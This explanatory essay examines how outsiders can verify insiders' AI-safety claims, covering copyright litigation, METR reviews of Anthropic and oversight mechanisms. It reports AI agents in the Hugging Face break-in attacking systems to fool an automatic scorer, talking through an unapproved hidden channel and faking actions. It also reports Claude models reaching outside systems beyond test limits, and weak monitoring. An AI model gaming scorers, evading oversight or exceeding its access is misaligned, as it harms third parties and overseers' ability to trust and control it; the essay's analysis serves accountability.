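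A reporter can't remove all of the risk that a source will be identified. California's shield law stops courts from holding journalists in contempt for refusing to name a source, and in *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006) a state appeals court applied it to websites that had published Apple's product secrets. Federal law has no general equivalent. The California law also doesn't stop a lab from searching its own records to see who opened a leaked file.

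## Can outsiders check what an insider says about AI safety?

A reporter can authenticate a leaked test log without learning whether the model is dangerous, whether the lab broke the law by releasing it, or whether the lab is careless in general. Insiders often make all these claims together, and each needs different evidence.

### Six kinds of claim

Suppose the engineer who noticed the skipped cyberattack test makes six statements about her lab.

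| Her statement | Kind of claim | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| "The log has no entry for the test." | Document | The complete log, and someone who can confirm where it came from |
| "My manager chose to release the model anyway." | Decision | Messages, meeting notes and testimony |
| "The model can plan a cyberattack." | Model's behaviour | Running the same version, or reading records of what it did |
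| "The release was illegal." | Legal conclusion | The facts, and a court's ruling on them |
| "Managers here don't listen to the safety team." | Culture | Many past decisions, interviews and staff surveys |
| "This lab will eventually cause a catastrophe." | Forecast | Time, though smaller predictions can be scored sooner |

Even if she is right about the log, her other claims could be wrong. For example, an untested model may turn out to be harmless.

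Documents are the easiest to check. Vox settled what OpenAI's exit agreement said by publishing it. Decisions are harder to check because people often make them in conversation and don't write down their reasons. For example, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in. A dated email could prove that they gave the warning. The break-in suggests they were right, since *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors failed to alert the researchers running the tests. But only the executives' own messages or testimony could show why they didn't act.

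### A legal conclusion: Balaji's fair-use essay

Suchir Balaji published his essay, *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?*, on October 23, 2024. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) covered his allegation together with a safety researcher's resignation. But Balaji's claim was about copyright and didn't depend on ChatGPT being dangerous.

Developers copy huge numbers of works to train a model, and copying without permission can infringe copyright unless it is fair use. American courts weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair: its purpose, the nature of the original work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Balaji argued that none of the four favoured ChatGPT.

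He put most weight on the effect on the market. He cited research showing that activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell after ChatGPT appeared. He also pointed out that OpenAI had paid some publishers for their data, and argued that it therefore deprived others of a fee when it trained on their work for free. On the amount copied, he accepted that models rarely reproduce a work closely, but he used information theory to argue that the more predictable a model's output is, the more of its information comes from the training data.

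The lawyers who told Fortune that the argument was weak could point to some good reasons. Copyright protects how an author expresses something, but anyone may use the facts and ideas. If ChatGPT learns from Stack Overflow how to sort a list and explains it in new words, the site may lose a visitor without losing anything the law protects. Balaji's measure of information doesn't separate expression from facts and ideas.

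His inside knowledge also mattered less than many readers assumed, because the disagreement was about the law, on which a researcher has no special authority. He had helped gather training data, so he could say what OpenAI copied. But OpenAI openly said that it trained on publicly available material and argued that this was fair use.

Judges have since ruled on similar questions in other companies' cases:

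- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (February 2025), a judge rejected a fair-use defence from a company that had used a rival's legal summaries to build a competing search tool. The tool wasn't generative AI, and the company appealed.
- In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.
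- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had offered no meaningful evidence of harm to their market. He added that training without permission would often be illegal, since AI could flood the market with competing works.

Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the argument in Balaji's essay about lost licence fees. They disagreed on his broader point about markets. Chhabria took a version of it seriously, while Alsup compared it to complaining that schools teach children to write well.

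The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let the newspaper's main infringement claims go ahead, and the court has combined the case with similar ones from authors and other newspapers. In January 2026, Stein, who had not yet ruled on fair use, upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Those conversations could show how often ChatGPT gives people the substance of a newspaper's articles, which Balaji could only estimate.

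### A model's behaviour: the Hugging Face break-in

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were copies of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The public first heard about the break-in from Hugging Face. Most of the dates below come from Forlini's account. Moon (2026) reported OpenAI's July 29 disclosure in *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services*.

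| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Its own agents were responsible |
| July 29 | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Hugging Face's technical account; OpenAI's agents had breached other services too |
| August 5 | OpenAI, at a security conference | The agents had been secretly communicating, with related activity since May |
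| August 26 | OpenAI | A 37-page report |
| August 26 | METR and Redwood Research | A 91-page independent analysis |

An insider could hardly have reported the break-in sooner, because OpenAI didn't know that its own agents might be responsible. On July 17 the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. OpenAI found evidence implicating its agents three days later.

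OpenAI asked two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they worked unpaid at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI hadn't approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

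The outsiders also found from the transcripts that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents could already produce the answers. This corrected a common misunderstanding, since press accounts had described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test, and many readers took that to mean stealing the answers.

OpenAI had chosen the transcripts, so the investigators needed to know whether any were missing. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had sent each one, and estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the channel. The check was sensible, but OpenAI had also supplied the messages.

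Wijk and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses. At least 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had faked, apparently as small experiments. The three researchers also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse it. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI's terms also kept the investigators from examining the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. In it, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. Forlini noted that the report also omitted the exact prompt OpenAI's researchers gave the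 agents. The outside analysis partly filled that gap by describing the instructions in general terms.

### How later incidents came out

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to give METR, Anthropic staff realised that the scan had missed some, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Preparing for METR's review therefore helped uncover the fourth incident.

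The UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, discovered the next incident. It reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms those figures. The institute had access to the model, so it could also replay the scenario, and it found that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unconnected person did not make it attack less often.

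People can agree on what a model did and still disagree about why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic had told Congress its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and had later backed away from that explanation. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Nobody disputed that the test environment was wrongly connected to the internet. The disagreement was about what the model's conduct showed about its goals, which no one can determine from a transcript alone.

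### A company's risk assessment: METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outsiders can test a lab's claim that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend) is unlikely. Anthropic makes the argument in four steps: its models probably can't hide strong abilities, the misbehaviour it knows about should do little harm, it probably hasn't missed serious misbehaviour, and its safeguards would probably catch much of what remains.

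In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read Anthropic's internal version of the report but had no wider access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all its conclusions.

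Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had much less confidence in the company's safeguards and training. The private report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version could have reached the right conclusion about the overall risk and still trusted the monitoring too much. That mistake would matter more as new models became more capable, because their limited ability would offer less protection.

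In November METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, this time with extensive non-public data. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

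METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much evidence is missing, but they can't judge whether it supports the estimate. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different estimate from the same evidence.

METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined what Anthropic had said in August about AI speeding up its research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet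 by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below two and it admitted that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

Trade secrecy doesn't explain this difference very well. A competitor gains little from learning that Anthropic was unsure, and by November the company was content for METR to publish the number. The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it hid how close the result was.

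METR's earlier reviews followed a similar pattern. In March, METR (2026) read an unredacted Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting arguments weak. In May, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. These criticisms are evidence that METR is independent, because an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published them.

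### Culture: David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay published in The Atlantic on October 3, he called the company's culture "broken" and argued that AI labs need the rigour of a nuclear plant. In his view, OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

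He objected in particular to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He cited the Hugging Face break-in.

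OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This doesn't really answer Robinson, because a company that fixes its safeguards after every failure is doing what he described. A better defence would be that real users expose problems that no laboratory test would find, and that it is safer to discover them while models are fairly weak. His objection would then depend on whether the next failure will still be small enough to learn from.

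His job gave him a good view of how OpenAI prepared its launches, but a poorer view of teams he didn't work with. An investigator could test his account against the 12 launches. For each, she could find out whether the safety staff had asked for more time, whether they got it, and which tests finished only after managers had set the launch date. If managers refused a delay for ten of the 12, that would support his account, but a single refusal would show very little.

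After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, an independent board held more than 200 formal interviews, read NASA's internal emails, and concluded that the agency's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam that struck the wing. OpenAI has published nothing that would let outsiders do a similar study, and a resignation essay can't replace one.

### Forecasts

Jacob Coxon has warned that humanity will probably lose control of AI. Nobody can verify this in time for the answer to be useful, but people can examine his reasons and ask him for predictions about the next year or two.

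One common way to score a prediction is to square the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A person who gives something a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the average over many predictions shows whether the person's confidence is justified. Daniel Kokotajlo has a public forecasting record. In 2021, before he joined OpenAI, he published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026, and many readers have found its predictions for the early years fairly accurate. This is a reason to take his later warnings seriously, but predicting better chatbots is a different task from predicting a disaster that has never happened.

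### Why the evidence is hard to get

Labs have legitimate reasons for secrecy beyond the risk that rivals or criminals will copy what they publish. Logs may contain customers' data or the passwords of other victims. Lawyers will also warn a company facing lawsuits that every admission can be used in court. OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained the research model in the Hugging Face case, and competitors would probably have found them useful. But the company itself decides what is too sensitive to publish, and it benefits if it can withhold embarrassing facts on those grounds.

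Outsiders may also be unable to test the model. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of the unreleased research model, so no outside expert could rent it and repeat the experiment. Companies also update their public models and retire old versions. If the engineer's claim is about the March version and the lab replaces it in June, a later test could give a different result even if she was right. Labs could avoid this problem by keeping a working copy of every model that someone has reported a concern about.

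Outsiders also can't judge an unreleased model by its record in public use. METR said it would have been less confident in its March conclusion if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

Evaluators usually depend on the lab's permission. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that the company can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

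The criticism of METR's position is sound, even though its published reviews have been fairly tough. An evaluator that knows a harsh report could end its relationship with a lab may censor itself without any pressure from the lab.

Reviewers who are both qualified and detached are hard to find, because few people can interpret a frontier model's transcripts, and most of them have worked at a lab, hope to, or have friends who do. Others have interests too, since rivals gain from a competitor's scandal, safety groups can raise money from one, and an insider may own shares or hold a grudge. None of these motives makes a claim false, so evidence that an outsider can recheck matters much more than anyone's reputation.

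### What subpoenas, audits and guaranteed access could add

| | What it can obtain | Main weakness | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena or lawsuit | Existing messages, logs and sworn testimony | Slow, and the public may never see the results | Documents, decisions and legal conclusions |
| Regular audit | The same checks every year, on a sample that the auditor chooses | The company usually pays the auditor | Whether a lab follows its own rules |
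| Voluntary access | Models, transcripts and staff, sometimes within weeks | The lab sets the terms and can end them | A model's behaviour |
| Access guaranteed by law | The same, without the lab's consent | Needs legislation, secure facilities and scarce experts | Unreleased models and disputed incidents |

The government has already issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Subpoenas work well for questions such as whether an executive read a warning. They are much less useful for finding out what a model can do, because even a company's complete files won't include results from tests that nobody ran.

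To check an insider's claim about how a model behaves, an outside investigator needs access to the model. According to The Decoder, METR says independent researchers must be able to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or test environments, interviews with staff, and tools for searching the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough investigations, they would remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. This could be very expensive for a large model, so it probably makes sense only after a serious incident.

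In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and he committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Jurkovic and colleagues conducted their October review under older and much narrower terms, which they expect to change.

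Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't send its supervisors away, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. That legal authority is important, but it isn't enough to ensure that problems get fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it and had seen many of its problems, but had not made the bank fix them.

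Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and can require the company to give them access to it, including its source code. It can do this when the documents it requested are insufficient, or to investigate serious risks across the EU.

American air-crash investigations offer a useful model for deciding what to publish. The National Transportation Safety Board lets a manufacturer's engineers take part in an investigation because they know the aircraft best, but the board alone decides what its report says. It can issue subpoenas, and courts can't use its conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide mistakes. An equivalent body for AI could let a lab argue that a passage would help competitors or hackers, then decide for itself whether to publish it. METR had to negotiate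 that decision with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in November most of its best evidence stayed private.
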